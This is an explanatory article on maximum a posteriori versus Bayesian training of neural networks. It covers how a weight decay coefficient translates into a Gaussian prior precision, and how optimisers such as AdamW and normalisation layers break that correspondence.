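# Maximum a posteriori and Bayesian training of neural networks, and the choice of prior precision

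## What are maximum a posteriori training and Bayesian inference?

Maximum a posteriori (MAP) training and Bayesian inference are two ways of fitting a neural network to data. Both start with a probability distribution over the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its behaviour. This distribution describes which weights are plausible before seeing any data. MAP training searches for the single most probable set of weights given the data and uses it for every prediction. Bayesian inference uses the data to update the whole distribution, then averages predictions over it.

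Most networks in use are trained by something close to MAP training, though the people who train them rarely call it that. The usual method minimises a loss and adds weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly towards zero at each step. *Gaussian Neural Networks* (2026) describes weight decay as a strong default and gives its common Bayesian interpretation, a Gaussian prior under which smaller weights are more probable. The inverse variance of this Gaussian, the prior precision λ, has to be chosen. It affects which weights MAP training finds and, in a Bayesian network, also how far the predictions spread.

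### Likelihood, prior and posterior

A network with a vector $w$ of $D$ weights maps an input $x$ to an output $f(x; w)$. The training set $\mathcal{D}$ holds $N$ pairs of inputs and targets. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) describes ordinary training as starting from a loss function that measures how far the outputs are from the targets. An optimiser then moves $w$ in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the average loss, and training ends with a single weight vector.

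To get from there to probabilities, read the loss as a negative log probability. The likelihood is the probability of the observed targets for a given setting of the weights:

$$p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)=\prod_{n=1}^{N}p\big(y_n\mid f(x_n;w)\big)$$

Writing the likelihood as a product assumes that the examples are independent. In regression, each factor is usually a Gaussian centred on the network's output, and its negative logarithm is the squared error up to a scale factor and an additive constant. In classification, the network outputs a probability for each class, and the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability is the cross-entropy loss. Training with squared error or cross-entropy therefore implies a choice of likelihood.

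The prior is the distribution over weights before the data come in. The standard one is a zero-mean Gaussian with the same precision λ for every weight:

$$p(w)=\left(\frac{\lambda}{2\pi}\right)^{D/2}\exp\left(-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2\right)$$

Here $\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights. Each weight has prior standard deviation $1/\sqrt{\lambda}$, so the prior puts about two thirds of the weights between −1 and 1 when λ = 1, and between −0.1 and 0.1 when λ = 100. For example, the benchmark in *probly* (2026), a work on uncertainty-aware machine learning, uses a prior standard deviation of 0.5, or λ = 4, for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For ImageNet, a much larger image collection, it centres the prior on the weights of a pretrained network, with standard deviation 0.05. That standard deviation measures spread around the pretrained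 weights, so it does not give the precision of a zero-mean prior.

Bayes' rule combines the likelihood and the prior into the posterior, the distribution over weights after seeing the data:

$$p(w\mid\mathcal{D})=\frac{p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(\mathcal{D})}$$

The denominator is the marginal likelihood, also called the evidence. It is the probability of the training data averaged over the prior:

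$$p(\mathcal{D})=\int p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw$$

The marginal likelihood is constant in $w$, so it only rescales the posterior to integrate to one. Because it depends on the prior precision λ, it can help in choosing λ.

### One weight vector, or all of them

The MAP estimate is the weight vector at which the posterior density is highest. Because the denominator is the same for every $w$, the search can ignore it, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

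$$w_{\text{MAP}}=\arg\max_{w}\;\big[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid w)+\log p(w)\big]$$

With the Gaussian prior, $\log p(w)$ equals $-\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ plus a constant. Maximising the sum of the log-likelihood and the log prior is therefore the same as minimising the training loss plus an L2 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of squared weights. How λ relates to an optimiser's weight decay coefficient ω depends on details of the loss and the update. Ordinary regularised training is thus MAP estimation, though only approximately in practice. *laplax* (2025), a paper on software for approximating posteriors, notes that exact MAP estimates are hard to obtain in deep learning, since an optimiser may stop early or settle at a local peak.

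The Bayesian prediction for a new input $x^*$ uses every weight vector, each in proportion to its posterior density. The result is the posterior predictive distribution:

$$p(y^*\mid x^*,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y^*\mid x^*,w)\,p(w\mid\mathcal{D})\,dw$$

A MAP network replaces this integral with the single term $p(y^*\mid x^*,w_{\text{MAP}})$, often called the plug-in prediction. *Disentangling the Gauss-Newton Method and Approximate Inference for Neural Networks* (Immer, 2020) describes MAP estimation as "learning by optimization" and Bayesian inference as "learning by integration".

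Integration is much harder than optimization. A grid with ten values per weight would need $10^D$ evaluations of the likelihood, and ResNet-18, a mid-sized image classifier, has about 11 million weights. So nobody computes the integrals exactly for a real network. The common workaround is to obtain S weight vectors from the posterior, or from an approximation to it, run the network once with each, and average the S predictions. The benchmark in *probly* uses S = 100. The accuracy of the average depends on how well the samples represent the posterior.

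### How to score a probabilistic prediction

A comparison between the two methods needs scores that take account of the stated probabilities as well as the best guess. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the held-out targets, summed or averaged over examples, so that lower is better. Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency: in the example of Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, out of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the predictions into M bins by confidence and takes the average gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its share of the n predictions:

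$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

If 60 of 100 predictions have average confidence 0.9 and are right 80% of the time, and the other 40 have confidence 0.6 and are right 60% of the time, the ECE is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

NLL and ECE can disagree. A classifier that ignores its input and always reports the overall class frequencies has an ECE near zero but is useless. NLL avoids this problem because, in expectation, it reaches its minimum only when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Accuracy can also disagree with both. When Guo and colleagues trained a 110-layer image classifier on CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10, but with a hundred classes), test error fell from 29% to 27% during a part of training when test NLL got worse. They also found that calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well beyond the value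 that gave the best accuracy. The best λ may therefore depend on which score is used.

The finding that modern networks are overconfident does not hold for all newer networks. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, a 2021 follow-up, found that some newer families of image classifiers are both highly accurate and well calibrated. A Bayesian method therefore has to improve on the calibration a given network already has, which can be good.

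### A worked example with four data points

Suppose a model has one weight, $y = wx$ plus Gaussian noise of variance 1. Four data points are all at $x = 1$, with targets 1, 2, 2 and 3, and λ = 1.

As a function of $w$, the likelihood is proportional to

$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\left[(1-w)^2+2(2-w)^2+(3-w)^2\right]\right)=\exp\left(-\tfrac12\left[4w^2-16w+18\right]\right)$$

This peaks at $w = 2$, the average of the targets, which is the maximum-likelihood estimate. The prior contributes a factor $\exp(-\frac12 w^2)$. Multiplying the two and completing the square gives

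$$\exp\left(-\tfrac12\left[5w^2-16w+18\right]\right)=\exp\left(-\tfrac12\left[5(w-1.6)^2+5.2\right]\right)$$

That is a Gaussian in $w$ with mean 1.6 and precision 5, so the posterior variance is 0.2. The precision of 5 is the sum of 4 from the data (1 for each point) and 1 from the prior. Since a Gaussian is highest at its mean, the MAP estimate is also 1.6. The prior has shrunk the estimate from 2 to 1.6, a factor of 4/5.

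The constant left over, 5.2, goes into the marginal likelihood, which here has a closed form:

$$p(\mathcal{D})=\frac{1}{(2\pi)^2}\cdot\frac{1}{\sqrt{5}}\cdot e^{-2.6}\approx 0.00084$$

The likelihood at the best-fitting value $w = 2$ is about 0.0093, eleven times larger, because most of the prior's mass lies on values of $w$ that fit these points worse.

Now predict at $x = 3$. The plug-in prediction is a Gaussian with mean 3 × 1.6 = 4.8 and variance 1, the noise alone. The Bayesian prediction has the same mean, but its variance has a second part, from the uncertainty about $w$. The course notes *Bayesian inference and prediction* derive the general formula, which for one weight is the posterior variance times $x^2$, plus the noise variance:

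$$3^2\times 0.2+1=2.8$$

The Bayesian predictive variance is 1.2 at $x = 1$, where the data are, and 21 at $x = 10$, because an error in the slope changes the prediction more at larger $x$. The plug-in variance is 1 everywhere.

Both methods predict 4.8 at $x = 3$, so the choice between them doesn't matter if the task is only to name one number under squared error, but it does when someone needs a probability. For example, the plug-in prediction gives a 1.4% chance that $y$ exceeds 7, while the Bayesian prediction gives 9.4%. If the true value turns out to be 5, the plug-in prediction has the lower NLL (0.94 against 1.44) because its distribution is narrower, but if the true value is 8, the Bayesian prediction has the lower NLL (3.26 against 6.04). Averaged over outcomes that follow the model and its prior, the Bayesian NLL is lower by about 0.39.

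More data narrow the gap. With 400 points at $x = 1$ and the same average target, the posterior mean would be 1.995, the variance at $x = 3$ would be 1.02, and the prior would hardly matter. In a model with several weights, this happens faster for some weights than for others. The textbook chapter *Regression* fits a line to three points, and the same prior pulls the intercept noticeably towards zero but barely changes the slope, which the data determine much better.

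The MAP and average predictions agree at 4.8 because the posterior is Gaussian, so its mean and mode coincide, and the model is linear, so its average output equals its output at the average weight. A neural network multiplies weights together across layers and applies nonlinear functions, so its posterior is not Gaussian and its average prediction generally differs from the prediction at any one weight vector. As a crude illustration, if the posterior is still Gaussian with mean 1.6 and variance 0.2 but the output is $w^2$, the output at the mean is 2.56, while the average output is 2.76, the square of the mean plus the variance. In the Bayesian setting, according to *Regression*, the MAP estimate "plays no special rôle"; it is one point of the distribution, and it matters because an optimiser can find it.

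### How MAP training became the default

Bayesian treatments of neural networks date from the early 1990s. *Bayesian Model Comparison and Backprop Nets* (MacKay, 1991) proposed a framework for comparing architectures, choosing the size and type of weight decay, and putting error bars on weights and outputs. A fuller paper, *A Practical Bayesian Framework for Backpropagation Networks* (MacKay, 1992), reported that the evidence correlated well with generalisation when the model suited the problem. MacKay approximated the posterior with a Gaussian around a trained solution. This kept the computation manageable, but the approximation could be poor because a network's posterior usually has many peaks.

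In *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, a revision of a 1994 doctoral thesis, Neal (1996) instead sampled from the posterior. Neal used hybrid Monte Carlo, now usually called Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. It is a Markov chain Monte Carlo method, which means it generates a long sequence of weight vectors whose distribution approaches the posterior. Neal also studied what functions a given prior on the weights implies as a network grows very wide, and concluded that Bayesian learning allows a large network to be used on a small data set without the usual fear of overfitting.

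Neither approach displaced optimisation. Immer explains that MAP estimation produces good results with a fraction of the computation and effort, and credits it with the major role in the successes of deep learning. Sampling used to take ten or a hundred times as much computation as ordinary training. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that this has changed, and that once each chain has a good starting point, sampling takes about as long as the optimisation that found it. They advocate sampling, but concede that practical adoption remains limited and that current uses typically involve only millions of weights. Even if they are right about the time, optimising and then sampling one chain takes roughly twice as long as training a single MAP network, and a prediction that averages 100 weight vectors needs 100 passes through the network instead of one.

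## How does a weight decay setting translate into a prior precision?

The Gaussian prior has a single parameter, its precision λ, and weight decay has a single coefficient, ω. For a typical image data set, the two differ by a factor of tens of thousands, and the exact factor depends on how the training code defines the loss.

### From a Gaussian prior to shrinking weights

As the previous section showed, the negative logarithm of the Gaussian prior is the L2 penalty $\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ plus the term $-\frac{D}{2}\log\frac{\lambda}{2\pi}$. This term does not contain $w$, so it has no effect on which weights minimize the loss, but it does contain λ, so it matters when λ is chosen from the data.

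Now suppose an optimiser minimises a penalty $\frac{\omega}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ by plain gradient descent with learning rate η. The gradient for weight $w_i$ is $\omega w_i$, so one step gives

$$w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta\omega w_i=(1-\eta\omega)\,w_i$$

Weight decay shrinks every weight by the same fraction ηω at each step. With η = 0.1 and ω = 0.0005, that fraction is 0.005%. One pass through 50,000 images in batches of 128 takes 391 steps and shrinks the weights by about 2%, so without the loss gradient they would halve in about 35 passes. In training, the loss gradient counteracts this shrinkage, and the weights settle where the two balance.

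Harvey, Petrov and Hughes (2024) explain in *Transfer Learning with Informative Priors* that stochastic gradient descent in the software library PyTorch adds $\omega w$ to the gradient instead of computing the penalty. This has the same effect and takes less computation. The two methods can give different results with optimisers that rescale gradients, such as Adam.

### Where the factor N comes from

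Write $\ell_n(w)$ for the negative log-likelihood of example $n$. The MAP estimate minimises a sum over examples plus the penalty from the prior:

$$\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(w)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Training code usually minimises an average instead:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ell_n(w)+\frac{\omega}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

Multiplying the second objective by $N$ leaves its minimum where it was and turns its penalty into $\frac{N\omega}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$. The two objectives then match if

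$$\lambda=N\omega$$

Harvey and colleagues get the same relation, with a prior variance of $1/(N\omega)$, although they call this variance a "precision parameter". $N$ is the size of the full training set. The batch size does not affect the relation, because the average loss on a random batch estimates the average over the full set.

In the four-point example from the previous section, λ = 1 and N = 4, so ω should be 0.25. Up to a constant, the average loss is $\frac12w^2-2w$, and adding $\frac{0.25}{2}w^2$ puts the minimum at $w = 1.6$, which matches the MAP estimate found before. Using the prior precision directly as ω = 1 would give $w = 1$, the MAP estimate for a prior four times as precise.

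### Other ways of writing the loss

The formula depends on the objective. In the table, NLL is the negative log-likelihood on the training examples, and σ² is the noise variance in regression.

| Training objective | Prior precision λ |
|---|---|
| mean NLL + $\frac{\omega}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $N\omega$ |
| mean NLL + $\omega\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $2N\omega$ |
| summed NLL + $\frac{\omega}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $\omega$ |
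| summed NLL + $\omega\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $2\omega$ |
| mean of $\frac12(y-f)^2$ + $\frac{\omega}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $N\omega/\sigma^2$ |
| mean of $(y-f)^2$ + $\frac{\omega}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$ | $N\omega/(2\sigma^2)$ |

The textbook-style *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) correctly matches a penalty $c\lVert w\rVert^2$ on a summed loss with a prior proportional to $e^{-c\lVert w\rVert^2}$, so a prior of precision $\lambda$ gives $c = \lambda/2$. The factor of one half is easy to overlook. *Benchmarking Bayesian Deep Learning on Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Tasks* (Band, Rudner and colleagues, 2022) gives the penalty for a prior of precision $\lambda$ as $\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$, which taken literally corresponds to a precision of $2\lambda$. This does little harm when someone tunes the coefficient on validation data, but it matters if they then use the tuned value as the precision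 in a Bayesian method.

Squared error needs the noise variance because the negative log-likelihood of a Gaussian is $(y-f)^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant, and most training code drops the σ². Multiplying the objective in the fifth row by $N/\sigma^2$ restores it and gives $\lambda=N\omega/\sigma^2$. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, the same ω implies a precision 100 times larger than with σ² = 1. *All You Need is a Good Functional Prior for Bayesian Deep Learning* (Tran, Rossi and colleagues, 2020) uses a summed squared error without the half, and its penalty coefficient is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. The last row covers PyTorch, whose built-in squared error has no half but whose weight decay does. In the four-point example, that combination with ω = 0.25 gives 1.78 instead of 1.6.

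Harvey and colleagues found two further discrepancies in the code for a 2022 transfer learning paper by Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues. The code divided the weight decay setting by the learning rate, so a nominal 0.0001 at a learning rate of 0.01 acted as ω = 0.01. It also applied ordinary weight decay, which is equivalent to a Gaussian prior centred on zero, on top of a Gaussian prior centred on the pretrained weights. The two priors multiply into a single Gaussian whose precision is the sum of theirs and whose centre is closer to zero than the pretrained weights.

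### Converting real settings

On the full CIFAR-10 training set (N = 50,000), a weight decay of ω = 0.0005 corresponds to a prior precision of λ = 25, or a prior standard deviation of 0.2. Papers on sampling from the posterior tend to quote the prior variance instead, which can be converted back to a weight decay. A variance of 1/5 means λ = 5, which with 40,960 training examples gives ω ≈ 0.00012, about a quarter of the first setting. The *probly* benchmark's prior standard deviation of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 corresponds to ω = 0.00008 if it uses all 50,000 images.

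The conversion also works for a prior centred on pretrained weights, as long as the penalty is on the distance from those weights. The *probly* benchmark's prior standard deviation of 0.05 is a precision of 400, which corresponds to a weight decay coefficient of about 0.0003 on ImageNet, with its roughly 1.28 million training images.

### A fixed prior means less weight decay on more data

A prior describes the weights before any data arrive, so it should not depend on the number of examples N. If the prior precision λ stays at 25, the weight decay ω has to fall as 1/N, from 0.005 for 5,000 images to 0.0005 for 50,000 and about 0.00002 for ImageNet. Keeping ω at 0.0005 makes the implied prior tighter as the data grow, with λ = 2.5, 25 and 640 for the same three dataset sizes.

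In the four-point example, increasing the data to 400 points with λ = 1 moved the estimate from 1.6 to 1.995, close to the average target of 2. With ω fixed at 0.25, the estimate stays at 1.6 for any number of points, because the penalty grows in proportion to that number.

Harvey and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained image classifier on subsets of CIFAR-10 ranging from 10 to 50,000 images, and searched over the same values of ω, from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, for every subset. These values correspond to prior precisions between 0.00001 and 0.1 for 10 images and between 0.05 and 500 for 50,000 images, so the two ranges barely overlap. Harvey and colleagues chose ω with a fifth of the training images held out, then retrained on all the images with the same ω, which raised λ by a quarter. This probably made little difference, since neighbouring values in the search were a factor of ten apart.

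A MAP estimate depends only on the ratio λ/N, so it can't be used to check whether λ and N are separately right. The posterior depends on both. In the one-weight model, 4 points with λ = 1 and 400 points with λ = 100 give the same MAP estimate of 1.6 if the average target is the same, but the posterior variance is 0.2 in the first case and 0.002 in the second. *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* (Osawa, Swaroop and colleagues, 2019) makes this point in general: multiplying the penalty coefficient and $N$ by the same constant doesn't move the minimum of a regularised loss, but it does change the posterior.

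### Data augmentation makes N ambiguous

Most image classifiers train on randomly altered copies of their images, such as crops and mirror images, and it is unclear how many examples these amount to. Counting every copy as an independent example overstates the amount of data, because *K* copies of one photograph carry much less information than *K* photographs. According to *Optimizing Data Augmentation through Bayesian Model Selection* (2025), counting them this way is equivalent to raising the likelihood to the power *K*, which can make the posterior too narrow and damage calibration.

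Counting each image once doesn't fully solve the problem. Over many passes, the optimiser sees many versions of an image and minimises the average of their negative log-probabilities. This amounts to using the geometric mean of the probabilities as the likelihood, and geometric means don't generally sum to one across the classes. If one version of a two-class image gets probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 and another gets 0.5 and 0.5, the geometric means are 0.67 and 0.22, which sum to 0.89. This is one way to understand an objection in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, where Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) argue that the randomly perturbed log-likelihood has no clean interpretation as a valid likelihood. Partly for this reason, they switched augmentation off for their HMC runs. In *Data augmentation in Bayesian neural networks and the cold posterior effect*, Nabarro,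 Fortuin and colleagues (2021) start from the same objection and propose several models in which augmentation does have a proper likelihood.

Osawa and colleagues kept data augmentation and increased $N$ to account for it. On CIFAR-10 they used $10N$, counting five crop positions (the four corners and the centre), each with and without mirroring. On ImageNet they used $5N$. Their results with the original $N$ had been slightly worse than expected, and the larger values improved them. The researchers give no firm explanation, and report that the exact factor mattered little after they slightly retuned the prior precision. By the argument that augmented copies are not independent data, this adjustment overcounts the evidence, so the improvement is hard to take as a sign that $10N$ is the true number of examples.

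In the CIFAR-10 setting above, ω = 0.0005 could thus mean λ = 25 (a prior standard deviation of 0.2) or λ = 250 (0.06). The MAP weights are the same either way.

### A separate precision for each layer

Different weights can have different prior precisions. If layer $l$ has its own weight decay coefficient $\omega_l$, the same derivation gives $\lambda_l=N\omega_l$. The regression loss in *Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Pearce, Leibfried and colleagues, 2020) allows every parameter its own prior variance. A more common choice is to use one precision for the pretrained body of a network and another for its newly added output layer, as some of the methods that Harvey and colleagues compare do. Another is to exempt certain parameters from weight decay, as Osawa and colleagues do for those of the normalisation layers. An exempt parameter has λ = 0, which is a flat prior of infinite variance.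 MAP estimation still works with this prior, but the marginal likelihood is undefined because a flat prior does not integrate to one.

Tran and colleagues also test a version that places a prior on each layer's variance. Their sampler alternates between drawing the weights given the variances and drawing each variance given the weights in its layer. For a layer with many weights, the drawn variance is close to the average squared weight, so each layer gets a precision that matches the scale of its weights.

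Even a single prior precision can correspond to different precisions in different layers, depending on how the network scales its weights. Tran and colleagues divide each layer's weighted sum by the square root of the number of inputs to the layer. With this scaling, a weight with prior variance 1 is equivalent to an unscaled weight with variance 1/400 in a layer with 400 inputs, and 1/84 in a layer with 84. Their λ = 1 therefore corresponds to λ = 400 and λ = 84 in those layers of a network without the scaling. Comparing precisions between papers requires checking how each paper scales its weights.

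### What small weights imply for the rest of the network

Even a prior standard deviation of 0.2 per weight (λ = 25) can produce very large values in a deep network, because each unit sums many weighted inputs. Ignoring biases, in a fully connected network with 512 units per layer and ReLU activations (which replace negative values by zero), the prior variance of a unit's input changes by a factor of $512/(2\lambda)$ from one layer to the next. With λ = 25 the factor is about 10, so typical values grow 3.2-fold per layer and more than 100,000-fold over ten layers. With λ = 256 they keep the same size at every layer, and with a larger λ they shrink. The effect of a given λ on the function therefore depends on the network's width and depth.

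The activation function matters too. Tran and colleagues gave every weight a standard Gaussian prior in their scaled notation and drew random functions from networks with tanh activations, whose outputs lie between -1 and 1. As depth increased from two to four to eight layers, the functions flattened into nearly horizontal lines.

The distribution of a unit's value also changes shape with depth. Vladimirova, Verbeek and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Priors in Bayesian Neural Networks at the Unit Level*, consider networks with independent zero-mean Gaussian weights and activations that grow linearly in at least one direction, as ReLU does. For a fixed input, they prove that the value $U$ of a unit in layer ℓ satisfies

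$$P(|U|\ge u)\le\exp\left(-u^{2/\ell}/K\right)$$

for some constant $K$, and that no larger exponent than 2/ℓ would do. In the first layer the exponent is 2, and the units are exactly Gaussian. In the second it is 1, and the tails are those of an exponential distribution. In the tenth it is 0.2, and extreme values are far more common.

A unit in layer 2 has heavier tails than a Gaussian because it is a sum of products of Gaussian weights and layer 1 units, and products of Gaussians have heavier tails. A standard Gaussian variable exceeds 5 in absolute value about 6 times in 10 million. The product of two independent standard Gaussians has the same variance but exceeds 5 about 2 times in 1,000.

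To check the theorem, Vladimirova and colleagues simulated a ReLU network with 100 layers, narrowing from 1,000 units to 10, and drew 100,000 sets of weights from the prior. The distribution was Gaussian in the first layer, and its tails became heavier with depth until it was extremely flat in the last layer.

Taking the negative logarithm of each unit's approximate density gives a penalty of $|U|^{2/\ell}$ in layer $\ell$. This is the unit's squared size in layer 1, its absolute size in layer 2 (the penalty of the Lasso, a regression method that sets some coefficients to exactly zero), and a fractional power of its size in deeper layers. Suppose a layer can have either one unit at 10 or ten units at 1. In layer 1, the penalty is 100 for the single large unit and 10 for the ten small ones. In layer 10, it is about 1.6 for the single unit and still 10 for the ten. The same Gaussian prior on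 the weights therefore favours evenly spread activity in the first layer and a few large units in the deep ones.

This translation is only approximate, and it leaves out a term for the dependence between units. Weight decay also doesn't apply these penalties in training. They would come from finding the most probable unit values, but MAP training finds the most probable weights, and its penalty is the squared norm of the weights at every depth. The heavy tails also weaken in wide networks, where earlier work showed that the units approach a Gaussian distribution if the prior variance is inversely proportional to the width.

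## When does weight decay stop acting as a Gaussian prior?

The relation λ = Nω assumes plain gradient descent, where shrinking the weights and penalising their squares are the same operation. Most large networks use other optimisers and normalisation layers, and either can break the relation.

### Adam with an L2 penalty, and AdamW

Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size of each weight, keeps a running average $m$ of the weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its squared gradient. It then steps by roughly $m/\sqrt{v}$, so weights with large and small gradients move at similar speeds. Write $L(w)$ for the mean negative log-likelihood and η for the learning rate. Adam with an L2 penalty adds the penalty's gradient before the averaging:

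$$g_t=\nabla L(w_{t-1})+\omega w_{t-1},\qquad w_t=w_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

AdamW leaves the penalty out of the gradient and shrinks the weights directly:

$$g_t=\nabla L(w_{t-1}),\qquad w_t=(1-\eta\omega)\,w_{t-1}-\eta\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\varepsilon}$$

The hats mark a correction for the averages starting at zero, and ε is a tiny constant, usually $10^{-8}$, that prevents division by zero.

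Without gradient noise, Adam with an L2 penalty stops only where $\nabla L(w)+\omega w=0$, which is the condition for a stationary point of the penalised loss. Training can therefore still be interpreted as MAP estimation with prior precision λ = Nω. AdamW does not stop at such a point, because it rescales the loss gradient but not the decay.

*Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization* (Loshchilov and Hutter, 2017) introduced AdamW and proved that no single L2 coefficient reproduces decoupled decay in optimisers that rescale gradients unevenly across weights. The paper also explained that the L2 penalty works poorly in Adam because Adam divides the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{v}$ along with the loss gradient, so weights with large gradients shrink less at each step. On small-image classification, AdamW cut test error by about 15% relative to Adam with the L2 penalty, which is the version that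 corresponds to a Gaussian prior.

Momentum raises a similar problem in ordinary gradient descent. If the decay is added to the gradient, λ = Nω still holds. If the decay is decoupled and the momentum buffer sums past gradients with factor β, the buffer amplifies the loss gradient by 1/(1−β) but not the decay, so the prior precision becomes (1−β)Nω. With β = 0.9, that is a tenth of Nω.

### What AdamW converges to

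Suppose AdamW sees the exact gradient and settles down. Then $\hat m_i=g_i$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_i}=|g_i|$, and the weights stop changing when

$$\omega w_i=-\frac{g_i}{|g_i|+\varepsilon}$$

The right-hand side always lies between −1 and 1, so every weight lies between −1/ω and 1/ω. If $|g_i|$ is much larger than ε, then $w_i\approx\pm1/\omega$. If $|g_i|$ is much smaller than ε, the condition becomes $g_i+\varepsilon\omega w_i\approx0$, which is the stationarity condition for an L2 penalty of strength εω.

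Solving for $g_i$ and integrating gives the penalty that covers both cases:

$$R(w_i)=-\varepsilon\left(|w_i|+\frac{1}{\omega}\log\big(1-\omega|w_i|\big)\right)$$

This penalty is close to $\frac{\varepsilon\omega}{2}w_i^2$ near zero and rises to infinity at the edge of the box. Multiplying it by −N and exponentiating gives a prior density. With N = 50,000, ω = 0.01 and ε = $10^{-8}$, the density at $w_i=50$ is still 99% of its value at zero, so the prior is almost uniform between −100 and 100. A Gaussian prior with precision λ = Nω would instead have a standard deviation of 0.045.

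The four-point example, where the mean loss has gradient $w-2$, shows the difference:

| ω | Adam with L2 penalty | AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 |

The L2 penalty pulls the estimate towards zero at every ω. AdamW returns the maximum-likelihood estimate of 2 as long as the box contains it, and 1/ω otherwise. The two estimates agree at ω = 1 only by coincidence.

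Xie and Li (2024), in *Implicit Bias of AdamW*, proved a general version without ε. If full-batch AdamW converges, with a learning rate that never increases and whose sum is infinite, its limit satisfies the first-order conditions for minimising the loss inside the box. Their proof treats Adam as a smoothed version of sign descent, which steps by the sign of each gradient. Sign descent with decay can be written as

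$$w_t=(1-\eta\omega)\,w_{t-1}+\eta\omega\left(-\frac{\text{sign}(g_t)}{\omega}\right)$$

Each step moves the weights a fraction ηω of the way to the corner of the box whose coordinates have the opposite signs to the gradient's. This is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimising a function inside a bounded region.

Xie and Li trained a two-layer transformer on the Penn Treebank, a small text collection, with full-batch gradients. In the settings that met their conditions, the largest weight stayed near or below 1 with ω = 1 and near or below 0.5 with ω = 2. With Adam's usual averaging constants, 0.9 and 0.999, it exceeded both limits because the decay per step was too fast for the slow average of squared gradients.

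The theorem assumes convergence, but Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), who arrive at the same box constraint, note that nobody can yet prove that AdamW converges. They also analyse Muon, an optimiser that normalises the update to a whole weight matrix, and find that decay instead limits the largest singular value of each matrix to 1/ω.

Small batches change the picture again. When noise dominates the gradients, $\sqrt{v_i}$ settles near the typical size $s_i$ of the noisy gradient and stays there even when the average gradient is close to zero. The stopping condition becomes $g_i+\omega s_i w_i=0$, an L2 penalty with a different strength for every weight. Loshchilov and Hutter proved the corresponding result for an optimiser whose rescaling is fixed. The implied precision is

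$$\lambda_i=N\omega s_i$$

This penalty has the form of a Gaussian prior, but its precision $\lambda_i$ depends on the batch size and, through the gradients, on the data. Quadrupling the batch size halves the gradient noise and therefore $\lambda_i$. With N = 50,000, ω = 0.01 and $s_i$ = 0.001, the precision is $N\omega s_i$ = 0.5 instead of $N\omega$ = 500.

### A prior on a moving target

Decoupled weight decay follows from a different Bayesian model. Aitchison (2018), in *Bayesian filtering unifies adaptive and non-adaptive neural network optimization methods*, considers the best value of each weight given the current values of all the others. This value drifts during training as the other weights change, so the optimiser has to track a moving target $w^*$, and each gradient is a noisy measurement of where it is.

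Aitchison models the drift as

$$w^*(t+1)\sim\mathcal{N}\left(\Big(1-\frac{\eta^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big)\,w^*(t),\;\eta^2\right)$$

The noise η² spreads the target out and the factor in front pulls it back towards zero, so without any data the target would keep a Gaussian distribution with variance σ². The Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking such a target, alternates between two steps. The prediction step multiplies the current estimate by $1-\eta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The correction step then adds the gradient of the log-likelihood times the current uncertainty about the weight.

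The shrinkage happens in the prediction step, so the uncertainty never rescales it. When the gradients are very informative, the uncertainty approaches $\eta/\sqrt{\langle g^2\rangle}$, where $\langle g^2\rangle$ is the average squared gradient. This is Adam's step size, and the whole update becomes AdamW. When the gradients carry little information, the uncertainty stays at $\sigma^2$ and the update becomes ordinary gradient descent.

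The derivation explains the form of AdamW better than the strength of its weight decay. Aitchison suggests values near 0.001 for both η and σ², which would shrink the weights by 0.05% per step, but replaces the derived rate with a free parameter "to match current best practice". The derivation also assumes a quadratic loss and approximates the curvature by the squared gradient.

Even with the derived rate, the filter's distribution differs from the posterior $p(w\mid\mathcal{D})$ because it describes where one weight's best value is now, given the other weights, and gradually discounts old gradients because that value has moved. The variance σ² is part of a model of the training process, so ω does not determine the precision of a prior on the finished network.

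### When the size of the weights has no effect

Normalisation layers rescale the signals inside a network to a standard size. If one directly follows a layer, multiplying that layer's weights $w$ by any positive number $r$ leaves the network's output unchanged, so $L(rw)=L(w)$. Shrinking these weights therefore always lowers the L2 penalty without changing the loss $L$. As a result, the penalised loss has no minimum at any non-zero weight size, and the MAP estimate for these weights does not exist.

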